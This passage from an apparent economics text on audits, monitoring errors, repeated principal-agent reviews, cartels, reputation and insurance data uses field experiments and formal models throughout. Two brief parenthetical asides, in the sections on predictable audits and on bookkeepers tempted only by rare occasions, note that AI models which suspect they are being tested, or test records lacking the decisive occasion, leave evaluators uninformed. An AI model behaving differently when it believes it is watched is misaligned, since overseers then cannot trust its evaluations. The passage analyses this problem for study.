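Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, because the auditors rarely found enough evidence for a prosecution. They reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as missing receipts or informal tenders, and honest but disorganized officials could also have caused them. Villages with better administrative scores did have less money missing, so the findings were some evidence of theft. Officials had more to fear from their neighbors, because the auditors presented their results at a public meeting. Olken estimates that an audit would cut missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years.

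Olken also invited more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, which made little difference on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalyzed his data and found that giving villagers a larger role substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in audited ones. An audit can therefore weaken other checks, perhaps because villagers leave the monitoring to the auditors.

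### When auditors make mistakes

If a violation gains the agent g, auditors wrongly punish a fraction α of innocent agents, and they miss a fraction β of violators, the fine that deters an agent who doesn't mind risk must be greater than

g / (1 − α − β)

If violating a rule yields a gain of 10 and inspections make no errors, any fine above 10 deters violations. With 10% false alarms and 30% missed detections, the fine must exceed 16.7. Swapping the two error rates would not change this threshold, because a missed detection makes violating more attractive by the same amount that a false alarm makes complying less attractive.

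A wrongful fine hurts risk-averse agents more than a deserved one. An agent who is wrongly fined has gained nothing from a violation, so he is poorer than a fined violator, and each unit of money matters more to him.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested how wrongful acquittals and convictions affect stealing among Italian students. Each student started with €10 and could steal another €10 from a stranger, and anyone convicted was fined €10. When there were no errors, stealing gained nothing and 29% stole. When half of the thieves escaped conviction, 81% stole, and when half of the innocent were convicted, 87% did. Both kinds of error made stealing worth €5 more on average than not stealing, so it isn't surprising that most students stole. In a larger follow-up, where each student made only one decision, 75% stole with wrongful acquittals and 92% with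 wrongful convictions.

The gap disappeared when the researchers changed the starting amounts so that both errors should make stealing equally tempting to someone who dislikes risk. The students seem to have disliked the risk of a wrongful fine, and its injustice made no measurable difference. A principal who cares only about deterrence therefore has good reason to worry at least as much about false alarms as about missed detections.

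### When auditors have reasons to lie

An auditor is also an agent whose effort the principal can't see. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factories chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees each, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

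Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed these incentives in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The researchers chose half the plants at random, assigned their auditors by lottery, and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

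Engineers also checked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution under the new one, so incentives explain much of the misreporting. Because the reforms came as a package, it is hard to say which part mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

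Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate. Limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

### Where to send the inspectors

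In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections at some Indian plants, assigning the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one visit a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

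Random audits are better than targeted ones for measuring how common violations are. If inspectors go where they expect trouble, the share of visits that find a violation will overstate the problem elsewhere.

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues used random audits for this purpose in Denmark. The tax authority took a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, thoroughly audited half of them and deliberately left the rest unaudited. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected taxpayers from both groups.

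The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks or other third parties had already reported to the government, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters both increased the income that people self-reported. Neither affected income that third parties reported, where there was little evasion to deter.

NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* found a modest overall evasion rate, because third parties report most Danish income. It attributes low evasion in rich countries more to this reporting than to moral reluctance. A clean return from someone whose employer reports all his income is therefore weak evidence that he is honest, because a dishonest person in the same position would probably file the same return. The audits missed any income that auditors could not trace, so actual evasion may be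 higher.

### Audits the agent can see coming

Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation and loses 100 if he is violating when an auditor arrives. Surprise audits on 20 days in every 100 would stop him completely. But if he can recognize 15 of those days in advance, only 5 audits remain among the other 85 days. His chance of an audit on any of those days is about 6%, so he violates on all 85 of them. The auditor finds him compliant on 15 visits out of 20, although he complied on only 15 days out of 100. If he recognized all 20 days, his record would be spotless and would say nothing about the other 80. (Models that suspect they are being tested create the same difficulty for AI developers.)

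In Gujarat, plants and auditors arranged visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters harder on the day of the visit. This could explain part of the gap between the auditors' reports and the engineers' unannounced checks. It can't easily explain why 73% of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Auditors under the new system also arranged visits in advance but still reported more pollution.

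An agent may also know what the auditor will check. The Indonesian auditors examined accounts and construction but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road; the average for all households was 30%. Officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but workers with many other social ties gained no similar advantage. Olken considers favoritism more likely, but not proven.

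## Judging a long record instead of one outcome

Bad luck can easily cause one failure, but it is much less likely to keep an agent's failure rate high over a thousand attempts. A principal who deals with the same agent many times can therefore forgive occasional failures and punish only a record that luck would rarely produce.

### How many accidents are too many

*An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (Rubinstein, 1979) considers offenses that people can commit by accident. For example, a driver's headlight may have failed a minute ago, or a taxpayer may have forgotten some of his income. A court that sees each person only once must either punish honest mistakes or let people offend deliberately. Rubinstein proves that a court that sees the same people repeatedly can avoid both by looking at how often each person has offended.

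Suppose someone who never offends on purpose still does so by accident in a fraction α of periods. After t periods, the court convicts him for a new offense only if his past rate of offending is above α + α_t, where

α_t = √(2kα(1 − α) ln ln t / t)

and k is any number greater than 1. The table shows the limits when α is 10% and k is 1.1.

| Periods so far | Accidents expected | Offenses allowed | Highest rate allowed |
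|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 15.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 119 | 12.0% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,066 | 10.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,721 | 10.1% |

The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far an average of independent events strays from its expected value. If k is above 1, the margin is slightly wider than the swings that luck keeps producing, so an innocent person is convicted only a finite number of times, whereas if k is below 1, he is convicted infinitely many times.

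People could exploit a fixed margin. If the court always allowed a rate of 12%, someone could offend on purpose just often enough to bring his rate to 11%. His luck would average out as his record grew, so after a finite number of convictions he could carry on forever without another. With no margin, the court would keep punishing innocent people. At any time, about half of them would have had slightly more accidents than expected, and the court would convict them for their next one. The margin therefore has to shrink slowly to zero.

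Under Rubinstein's policy, a person can still offend deliberately at times. With average luck, he has room for about 66 extra offenses over 10,000 periods, but his gain per period approaches zero as his record gets longer.

The proof assumes that people care only about their average satisfaction over an infinite future, which no finite number of convictions or deliberate offenses can change. Real defendants would care about both. After 100 periods, about 4% of innocent people will have had more than 15 accidents, and the court will convict them if they have another.

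The court also has to know how common accidents are. If it believes the rate is 10% when it is really 11%, it will eventually convict innocent people for nearly every accident, because the margin falls below one percentage point before the 10,000th period. It also has to allow for offenses it doesn't detect. If the accident rate is 10% and the court detects 20% of offenses, an innocent person's record should show offenses in about 2% of periods.

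Rasmusen (2001) points out that people in the model benefit as much from an accidental offense as from a deliberate one. This makes sense for someone who underpays his taxes, but not for someone the court accuses of an offense that never happened.

### Periodic reviews

Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, studies people who care more about the near future than the distant future. His principal uses a *review strategy*:

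1. She pays the agent a flat wage for a fixed number of periods, whatever his results.
2. She then counts his successes. The pass mark is the number she would expect from a diligent agent, minus a margin for bad luck.
3. If he passes, she starts a new review and ignores his earlier results.
4. If he fails, there is a penalty phase, in which she pays him by results under the best single-period contract. After a fixed number of periods, she starts a new review.

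Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time when he works and 40% when he shirks. A review lasts 100 periods and the pass mark is 72 successes.

| How often he shirks, at random | Success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 98% |
| 1 period in 10 | 76% | 85% |
| 1 period in 4 | 70% | 38% |
| 1 period in 2 | 60% | 0.8% |

This review reliably catches an agent who shirks half the time, but usually misses one who shirks a tenth of the time. Raising the pass mark to 76 would fail 13% of diligent agents and still pass 55% of those who shirk a tenth of the time.

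A longer review is more effective. With 1,000 periods and a pass mark of 768, a diligent agent fails only 0.6% of the time, and an agent who shirks one period in ten passes 29% of the time. The margin for bad luck rises from 8 successes to 32 but falls from 8% of the periods to 3.2%. Radner's margin likewise grows faster than the square root of the review's length, so diligent agents rarely fail, but more slowly than the length itself, so the share of periods an agent can shirk and still expect to pass keeps shrinking.

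An agent who can see his own results won't work equally hard throughout the review. If he works, he will reach the pass mark of 72 successes after about 90 periods, and he then has no reason to work in the last ten. He also has no reason to work once he has failed 29 times, because he can no longer pass. Radner suggests giving the agent a share of any successes above the pass mark, and making the penalty phase longer the further he falls short. Radner didn't know whether these changes would produce the best arrangement.

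The principal is also tempted to end the review early once the agent has passed the mark and begun to coast. In Radner's model, the agent deters this by threatening to act only in his immediate interest for a long time if she stops paying the flat wage. The arrangement therefore doesn't need a court to enforce a long-term contract.

Reviews deter shirking only if the agent is patient. In the 169/64 example, suppose the principal pays a flat 146 during reviews and uses the 169/64 contract in the penalty phase. An agent who works gets 10.08 units of satisfaction per period during a review and 10 during the penalty phase. Each penalty period therefore lowers his satisfaction by only 0.08 units, while each period of shirking during a review raises it by 2. Even if the principal were certain to catch him, it would take about 24 penalty periods to cancel the gain from one period of shirking. And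 if he values each period 1% less than the one before, a loss 100 periods away counts only 37% as much as the same loss today.

Radner proves that, if both sides are patient enough, sufficiently long reviews bring them as close as they like to the first-best. In *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (1981), he had found a similar result for relationships with a fixed end, but that result requires people to pass up very small gains from breaking the agreement.

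### Price wars that punish nobody

In a cartel, firms agree to restrict their output to keep the price high, but each could profit by secretly selling more. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyzes a cartel whose members can see the market price but not each other's output. A low price could mean that someone cheated or that demand was weak. The firms agree on a *trigger price*. If the price falls below it, they compete normally for a fixed number of weeks and then go back to restricting output.

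Suppose a price war costs each firm 100 in lost profit. When nobody cheats, weak demand starts a war in 2.5% of peaceful weeks. A firm that secretly sells more gains 3 a week but raises the risk of a war to 6%. The extra risk costs it 3.5 a week on average, which is more than it gains, so it doesn't cheat. Weak demand still starts a price war about once every 40 peaceful weeks.

Each firm in the model understands the others' incentives, so it can work out that nobody cheated and that a low price only reflects weak demand. The firms start a price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, every firm would have a reason to sell more. Once the others are competing, no firm can gain by restricting its own output alone.

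In this model, price wars are part of how a successful cartel works. Economists had often taken them as a sign that a cartel was falling apart, and some argued that governments had little need to intervene in industries where they occurred.

### The railway cartel

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested the theory on the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of American railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. According to Ellison's (2022) lecture *Dynamic Competition*, the cartel began with three members and hired a consultant, Albert Fink, to organize it. Fink had people count the railcars leaving Chicago, so the railroads knew how much grain each of them carried, but they didn't know whether a rival was offering secret discounts (Ellison, 2022). A railroad that lost traffic therefore couldn't tell whether it had been unlucky or a rival had cheated.

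Porter looked for two levels of pricing in 328 weeks of data from 1880 to 1886. He accounted for when the Great Lakes were free of ice, because ships then took some of the grain. He identified the price wars from reports in the trade press and, separately, with a statistical method that estimates from prices and shipments how likely each week was to belong to a war. He rejected the hypothesis of a single level of pricing.

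Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, repeated his calculations. For a given amount of grain, prices were about 45% higher in peaceful weeks than in price wars when the weeks were classified by press reports, and about 87% higher when they were classified by the statistical method. The two methods often disagree about which weeks were peaceful. The press reports imply price wars in 38% of all weeks, and the statistical method in about a quarter. For 1885, the press reports give 12 peaceful weeks and the statistical method gives 26.

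Green and Porter's theory predicts two levels of pricing, but a cartel that kept collapsing and re-forming could also produce them. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what started the price wars. Ellison (1994) found that wars were more likely after unexpectedly low demand, or when one railroad had an unusually large share of the traffic. But both effects were only marginally significant, and they were too weak to have deterred cheating. He also found some evidence that railroads gave secret discounts. In his later slides, Ellison suggests that the cartel may have been poorly designed, or that he may have misdated the wars or missed a stronger trigger.

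Mariuzzo and Walsh found that unexpected changes in the New York grain price set off the price wars and that unusual market shares did not. If they are right, the railroads were punishing each other for luck, even though they could have looked up the grain price in the newspaper. A well-designed cartel would presumably have allowed for that price before blaming anyone. The evidence that the cartel had price wars is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it used them in the way the theory describes.

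### Why it can help to look less often

In Green and Porter's model, firms check the price in every period. In 1991, Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed that partners can sometimes do better by delaying the information and judging several periods together.

The 169/64 example helps explain why. In that example, shirking triples the chance of failure. If the principal judges every period separately, deterring shirking lowers a diligent agent's satisfaction by an average of 1 unit per period.

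Suppose instead that she keeps the results secret for several periods and punishes him only if he failed in all of them. Shirking in just one of those periods still triples his chance of punishment, so a diligent agent still loses an average of 1 unit per review, but each review now covers more periods. The table ignores discounting of future losses.

| Periods judged together | Diligent agents punished per review | Penalty needed | Average loss per period |
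|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 25 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 125 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,125 | 3,125 | 0.2 |

The penalty grows fivefold with each additional period, so the agent must have a lot to lose. In a repeated relationship, he mainly stands to lose his future in it, which a patient agent values more.

The results must be kept secret from the agent here, because an agent who learned that he had succeeded in the first of five periods would know he was safe and would shirk in the other four. Secrecy would also stop Radner's agent from shirking once he had reached the pass mark, because he wouldn't know he had reached it.

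Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, show that patient people usually gain little from this secrecy. They compare how quickly the loss from hidden actions disappears as people become more patient, first when everyone sees the results at once, and then when only a principal or mediator sees them and can commit to how she will use them.

Let δ be the value of a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now. If people choose from a finite list of actions, the loss with public results shrinks roughly in proportion to √(1 − δ) as δ approaches 1. Secrecy can reduce this loss by at most a factor proportional to √(−ln(1 − δ)). When δ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, √(1 − δ) falls to a tenth of its value, while √(−ln(1 − δ)) rises only from 2.1 to 3.0. In standard principal–agent models where effort varies smoothly, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ with or without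 secrecy, and for very patient people it is almost exactly the same size in both cases.

Judging several periods together makes the evidence more accurate, but it also requires larger rewards and punishments. Large punishments are harder to carry out by shifting future benefits from one person to another, so they tend to destroy benefits instead. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that this drawback nearly cancels the gain in accuracy.

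Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found a larger gain because the partners in their model couldn't tell who was to blame, so they could only punish everyone together. Everything an innocent partner loses is then wasted. The savings in the table are therefore a better guide to price wars than to pay cuts, where the principal keeps the money the agent loses. Secrecy may also help more when people are less patient. But Sugaya and Wolitzky's model leaves out the practical benefits of feedback, such as helping the agent improve.

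### When everyone would rather forgive

After the price falls, a price war will hurt every firm in Green and Porter's model, so they would all gain by agreeing to skip it.

Green and Porter reply that everyone understands why the price wars are necessary. This explains why the firms want the rule, but not why they would apply it today instead of forgiving this fall in the price and promising to punish the next one. They would have the same reason to forgive the next one. The model shows that no firm can gain by backing out of a price war alone, but it doesn't rule out the firms backing out together.

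Radner's penalty phase has the same weakness. In the example with a flat wage of 146, the principal pays an average of 148 during the penalty phase and the agent is slightly worse off, so both would gain by starting a new review immediately. This temptation to renegotiate lasts for the whole penalty phase, whereas with a single 169/64 contract it ended when the result arrived.

The principal could avoid this problem with a penalty that benefits her. After a failed review, she could cut the flat wage from 146 to 144 for a while and keep reviewing the agent's work. He would lose as much per period as he does in Radner's penalty phase, but she would save 2 per period, so she would not want to forgive him. This works only if the threat of a longer pay cut keeps him working during the first one.

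A cartel that can't tell whom to blame has no such option. The railroads had an organization through which they could have agreed to forgive each other, but they spent at least a quarter of their time in price wars. One possible reason is that they didn't know everyone was innocent. If some of them were giving secret discounts, as Ellison's evidence suggests, forgiving a rival would have been much less attractive than it is in the theory.

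## Whether a long record reveals what kind of agent one has

Reviews and price wars are ways of using a record to keep people working, but a principal can also use a record to select agents. The more alike good and bad agents behave, the longer it takes to tell them apart, and a clever agent may imitate a better one.

### When each type fails at a fixed rate

Suppose good agents fail at 5% of their tasks and bad agents at 8%, whatever anyone pays them. Each failure multiplies the odds that the agent is bad by 8/5, and each success multiplies them by 92/95. It is easier to add logarithms. A failure adds 0.470 to the natural logarithm of the odds, and a success subtracts 0.032. A bad agent's record therefore adds an average of

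0.08 × 0.470 − 0.92 × 0.032 ≈ 0.008

per task. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, explain that the actual rate of learning settles down to it as the record grows. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so a principal who starts with even odds needs about 850 tasks on average to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. If she starts out thinking that only 5% of agents are bad, she needs about 1,220.

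| Good agents fail | Bad agents fail | Log-odds per task | Tasks needed for 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.15 | 45 |
| 5% | 8% | 0.0081 | 850 |
| 5% | 6% | 0.00099 | 7,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.000076 | 91,000 |

After 850 tasks, about one bad agent in six will still have been lucky enough that the odds of his being bad are below 20 to 1. Clearing a good agent to the same standard takes about 990 tasks.

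### When the agent can imitate

A clumsy agent fails 8% of the time however hard he tries, but a lazy one can work hard for as long as he benefits from looking diligent. Economists usually study this with a *committed* type, who always works whatever his incentives, and a *strategic* type, who works only when he gains by it.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) illustrates the problem with a two-by-two game. Mailath and Samuelson describe the agent as a firm that meets a new customer in every period. The firm works or shirks, and the customer either trusts it and orders a customized product or chooses a safer standard one. The firm's payoff is listed first.

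| | Customer trusts | Customer plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm works | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm shirks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm always gets 1 more by shirking than by working, and a customer wants to trust it only if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to work. If they played just once, the firm would shirk, the customer would play safe, and each would get 1. A firm that could commit to working would get 2.

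Customers can't see a firm's effort, but they can see how every earlier product turned out. Suppose a product succeeds 80% of the time if the firm works and 40% if it shirks. If customers know that the firm is strategic, its average payoff is at most 1.5, however patient it is, because they have to punish failures to keep it working, and 20% of products fail even when it works.

Now suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is committed. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, proved that a strategic firm can then get almost 2 in every equilibrium, if it is patient enough. Mailath and Samuelson present a short proof by Olivier Gossner, which works like this:

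1. The strategic firm can always choose to work for every customer, as a committed firm would.
2. Customers give 1% weight to the forecasts that are right for such a firm. The probability they assign to its record is therefore never less than 1% of the true probability, so the logarithm of the ratio can never exceed ln 100, or 4.6.
3. A customer who plays safe must think that the firm is at most 50% likely to work, and so that the product is at most 60% likely to succeed. The true figure is 80%, so each such customer uses up at least 0.092 of the 4.6 on average.
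4. On average, then, no more than about 50 customers will ever play safe.

Each of those customers costs the firm 2. If the firm values each period 0.1% less than the one before, it is guaranteed an average payoff of about 1.9 per period. The prior hardly matters, because lowering it to one in a million would only raise the limit from 50 wary customers to about 150.

### Why the reputation wears out

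Cripps and colleagues prove that a strategic firm can't keep this reputation forever. In any equilibrium, the customers' belief that it is committed falls to zero with probability 1. It follows that if the firm is committed, the customers become certain of that too, since only a committed firm could leave them in doubt forever.

To see why, suppose customers never work out whether a strategic firm is strategic or committed. They must then eventually stop learning from its results, which can happen only if they expect a strategic firm to work as reliably as a committed one. They would then trust it as much after a failure as after a success, so it would have no reason to work. It would therefore shirk, contradicting their expectation.

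A single lapse barely damages the firm's reputation. Suppose customers are 99% sure that the firm is committed, and they correctly believe that a strategic firm would shirk one time in ten. A failure lowers their confidence to 98.8%, and a success raises it to 99.05%. Shirking once makes failure 40 percentage points more likely, so it lowers their confidence by only about a tenth of a percentage point on average. The firm gains 1 immediately. But if it keeps shirking one time in ten, after about 1,900 customers the average record will have moved the odds that it is committed from 99 to 1 in favor to 99 to 1 against.

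This is consistent with the guarantee of 1.9, which covers the firm's average payoff as seen from the start, when it has a reputation to use. The same calculation gives a lower guarantee as customers come to think commitment less likely. Once they put the chance at about one in 10 billion, the guarantee is only 1.5, which the firm might have got without any reputation. A more patient firm can benefit from its reputation for longer, but for any fixed degree of patience the benefit eventually ends.

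### What the theorem assumes

Each of the theorem's assumptions excludes a way for the firm's type to stay hidden.

- The type never changes. If it can change, an old record may describe what is in effect a different firm.
- Every result is possible after every action, which economists call *full support*. If customers could see effort perfectly, they could stop trusting the firm forever after one lapse. It would then gain 1 once and lose 1 in every later period, so a reasonably patient strategic firm would always work, and nobody would ever find out that it was strategic.
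- The results *identify* the action, meaning that customers could work out any fixed pattern of effort from enough results. Suppose the firm could also coast, with a 60% success rate. Customers who saw only successes and failures couldn't distinguish a firm that always coasts from one that works half the time and shirks the other half.
- The committed firm's behavior is not part of an equilibrium of the one-off game, and customers have only one best reply to it. If a strategic firm wanted to work anyway, it would behave just like a committed one, and customers would have nothing to learn from.
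- The game never ends, and the firm cares less about the distant future than about the present. If it cared about all periods equally, even a tiny change in beliefs could cost it a great deal in the long run, and the argument that one lapse is almost free would fail.

In a sequel, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), Cripps and colleagues show that reputations also disappear in games that end, if those games are long enough. They also disappear when the firm faces a single long-lived customer whose beliefs it can't observe, provided that it can eventually infer from the outcomes how she is behaving.

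Even with an endless record, the theorem helps only if the agent is tempted often. In the game, shirking pays with every customer. Compare a bookkeeper who would steal only on a night when the safe held a million. On ordinary days he does exactly what an honest bookkeeper does, for the same pay, so each clean day has a likelihood ratio of 1. If 5% of bookkeepers are like him, then after 10,000 ordinary days the chance that this one would steal is still 5%. (A test record for an AI system has the same gap if the tests never include the occasion that matters.)

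The principal would learn a little from a long record if the safe filled up at random without her knowing. If the chance of this were 1 in 10,000 each night and a thief always took the money, 10,000 nights without a theft would lower the probability that the agent is a thief from 5% to about 1.9%. One night when she knew the safe was full and he left the money alone would be much better evidence of his honesty, unless he suspected a trap or was waiting for a larger sum.

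### Types that change

*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) sets out a two-period version of Holmström's model of *career concerns*. At first, nobody knows the agent's talent, including the agent himself. His result is the sum of his talent, effort and luck. He earns a fixed wage in the first period, but his wage in the second equals what employers then think his talent is worth.

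If talent has a variance of 1 and luck a variance of 4, employers attribute a fifth of any surprise in a worker's results to talent. An extra unit of effort would raise his next wage by 0.2, so he works until the burden of another unit equals that gain, slightly discounted because the money comes later. Employers expect this effort and subtract it when they judge his talent, so he doesn't fool them. But he has to keep working, because they would mistake idleness for a lack of talent.

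If talent is fixed, this incentive fades as employers learn. After 20 results, they would attribute only a twenty-fifth of a new surprise to talent. Holmström's longer model lets talent drift. If it changes at random each period with a variance of 0.2, employers continue to attribute a fifth of each new surprise to talent, so the agent always has a reason to work. But however long his record is, the standard deviation of their uncertainty about his talent never falls below about 0.9.

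Mailath and Samuelson describe a related model in which a competent firm wants to show that it isn't inept. If the firm's type never changes, customers can become so sure of its competence that one more failure hardly matters to them, and the firm stops making an effort. If an inept owner might take over at any time without their knowledge, customers stay alert to failures. Their doubt can then benefit the firm by giving it a reason to keep making an effort.

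Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, study the Fudenberg–Levine setting when the firm can be replaced without customers seeing it. Suppose that a new firm takes over with a 1 in 1,000 chance each period, and that 1% of new firms are committed. Even after a terrible record, customers must then allow at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the current firm is committed, so a strategic firm's reputation can last. In the game above, this guarantees the strategic firm about 1.7 after any history if it discounts each period by 0.1%, as before.

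### Knowing the type and predicting the behavior

Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee depends on what customers expect the firm to do. Customers may trust the firm because they think it is committed, or because they think even a strategic firm would work at the moment. The bound of 50 wary customers limits the number of bad forecasts, and customers can forecast well long before they know the firm's type.

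Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which customers learn the firm's type and the firm still profits from its reputation. Customers see all past effort, and each period they also get a tip about the firm's type that is right 60% of the time. The tips eventually convince them that a strategic firm is strategic, but a very patient one is still guaranteed an average payoff of about 1.77. Whenever customers expect the firm to shirk and it works, their belief that it is committed jumps, and this can't happen too often before they start to expect work. If the tips are right 75% of the time, the guarantee falls below 1, which the firm can get just by shirking.

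The difference between the two kinds of knowledge is even clearer when customers have short memories. Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, studies customers who see how often a seller worked and shirked in the last few periods, but not in what order. eBay, for example, shows the number of good and bad ratings from the past six months. Pei assumes that effort costs the seller less when customers trust him, perhaps because buyers of the better version of a product need less help. A patient seller who might be committed can then get nearly the full value of a good reputation, even if customers remember only one period.

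A longer memory can make customers worse off. Suppose they see the last ten periods and a strategic seller shirks once in every ten. A customer who sees one lapse knows that he isn't committed to never shirking. But she also knows that he is only about 10% likely to shirk this time, so she trusts him, and he can keep shirking at that rate. If customers saw only the last two periods, a seller who shirked once in every two would be about 50% likely to shirk now, which may be enough to lose their trust. Pei proves that customers are sure of getting nearly their best possible outcome only if their memory is short enough.

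In Pei's model, a strategic seller with a spotless recent record will shirk at most once before permanently giving up on his reputation, so a spotless record is an excellent sign. Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz had earlier studied a model in which customers see the exact order of recent actions and sellers are *more* tempted to shirk when customers trust them. A strategic seller in that model builds a spotless recent record and then shirks at the first opportunity, so the same record means that a strategic seller is about to cheat his customers.

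## Telling hidden action from hidden type in insurance and credit data

A long record can help a principal judge one agent, but an insurer usually has short records of many thousands of agents and wants to know why some cost more than others.

Suppose 2,000 drivers look identical to their insurer. Half of them choose full cover, and 100 of these have an accident during the year. Of the 1,000 who choose basic cover, 60 have one. At least two explanations fit these numbers exactly:

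- **Hidden type.** Half of the drivers have a 12% chance of an accident and half have a 4% chance, whatever cover they have. Risky drivers want more protection, so they make up three-quarters of those with full cover and a quarter of those with basic cover.
- **Hidden action.** The drivers are all alike. Each has a 6% chance of an accident with basic cover and a 10% chance with full cover, because he takes less care when the insurer pays for the damage.

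In the first case people buy cover because they are high-risk, while in the second they take more risks because they are covered. If the insurer stopped selling full cover, there would still be 160 accidents in the first case, but only 120 in the second. Chiappori and Salanié (2002), in *Testing Contract Theory*, describe the same difficulty in health insurance, where people with better cover spend more on treatment. Making patients pay part of the bill will reduce waste if the cover causes the extra spending, but if sicker people simply buy better cover, it will only take away protection they want.

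### Testing for any hidden information

An easier question is whether the drivers know or do anything relevant that the insurer hasn't already allowed for. Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, proposed a test that uses two equations:

- The driver buys full cover if Xβ + ε > 0.
- He has an accident if Xγ + η > 0.

X is everything the insurer knows about the driver, such as his age and his car, and β and γ measure how much each of these facts matters. The errors, ε and η, stand for everything else. If either explanation is right, the errors should be positively correlated, meaning that drivers who buy more cover than X predicts also have more accidents than it predicts.

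The result depends heavily on getting X right. Suppose people with new cars buy more cover and also drive more. The insurer can see the car and charge for it, so this pattern isn't evidence of anything hidden, but a researcher who left the car out of X would find a correlation. Leaving out the way two known facts combine can also produce a misleading correlation. Chiappori and Salanié therefore recommend simple equations like these only for groups of similar people, such as young drivers. Young drivers also have little record for the insurer to use in setting premiums.

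Claims can also mislead because a driver with basic cover has no reason to report a dent in his own car. Drivers with full cover would therefore file more claims even if they had the same accidents. Most researchers avoid this problem by counting only accidents that involved several vehicles or an injury.

Chiappori and Salanié applied the test to French drivers with less than three years' experience. They estimated the two equations in two ways, and also sorted drivers into groups with identical profiles and checked whether cover and accidents were related within each group. None of these methods rejected a correlation of zero.

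Studies of other drivers have had mixed results. Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, found a positive correlation in another French dataset. *Testing for Asymmetric Information and Learning* reports one in Korea. It was stronger among new customers and inexperienced drivers, but the difference in the number of claims was economically small.

The correlation is clearer for annuities, which pay an income for life. People who buy them live longer than other people of the same age and sex. Among buyers at one large British company, those who chose payments that rose later in life lived longer, and those who chose policies that paid something to their heirs after an early death died sooner. Hidden type is the more natural explanation, since an annuity probably doesn't prolong anyone's life much.

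### When caution hides the correlation

A zero correlation between coverage and claims doesn't show that nothing is hidden. Suppose an insurer sells nursing-home cover to people it can't tell apart. Some know they are frail, while others are cautious, so they like insurance and also look after their health.

| | People | Buy cover | Enter a nursing home | Buyers who enter | Non-buyers who enter |
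|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 200 | 60% | 40% | 48 | 32 |
| Cautious | 200 | 60% | 10% | 12 | 8 |
| Others | 600 | 20% | 25% | 30 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 36% | 25% | 90 of 360 | 160 of 640 |

In both groups, buyers and non-buyers, 25% enter a nursing home, so the correlation test would show no link between buying insurance and entering a home, even though the frail know that their risk is four times that of the cautious.

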